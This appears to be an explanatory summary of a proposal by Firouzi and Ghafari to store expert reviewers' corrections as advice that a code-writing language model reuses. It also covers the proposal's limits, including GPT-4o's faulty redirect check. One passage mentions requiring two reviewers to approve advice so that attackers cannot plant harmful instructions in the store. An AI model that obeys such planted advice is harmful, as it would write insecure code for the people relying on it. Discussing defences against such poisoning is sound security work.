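A fixed paragraph can't include everything reviewers learn about a project. Firouzi and Ghafari propose storing experts' corrections for a model to reuse. Before writing code, the model would receive stored advice about similar cases. Analyzers and language models would check the code, and human experts would review their report. When the experts disagreed with the tools, the system would save the correction.

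Two reviewers would have to approve each new piece of advice, partly to stop an attacker from planting harmful instructions. Advice that led to accepted code would gain weight, and advice from experts would rank above general information about vulnerabilities. If the two conflicted, the system would refer the conflict to an expert.

Firouzi and Ghafari have not built or tested this system. Their main example is the faulty redirect check that GPT-4o wrote and the analyzers failed to flag. When the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects and disguised addresses, the model found and fixed the remaining problems. This shows that a useful hint can help with the program under review, but not that the system would find the right hint for other programs.

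Stored feedback could cover flaws that no analyzer has a rule for. A bank's reviewer could record that managers may freeze accounts only at their own branch, and the model would receive that rule the next time it wrote code for managers. But someone would first have to notice the missing limit. The proposal also requires an expert to approve every program, and few people who build an application alone could afford that. A model might also apply old advice to a task where the advice doesn't fit, as the models did with Semgrep's alert about network addresses.
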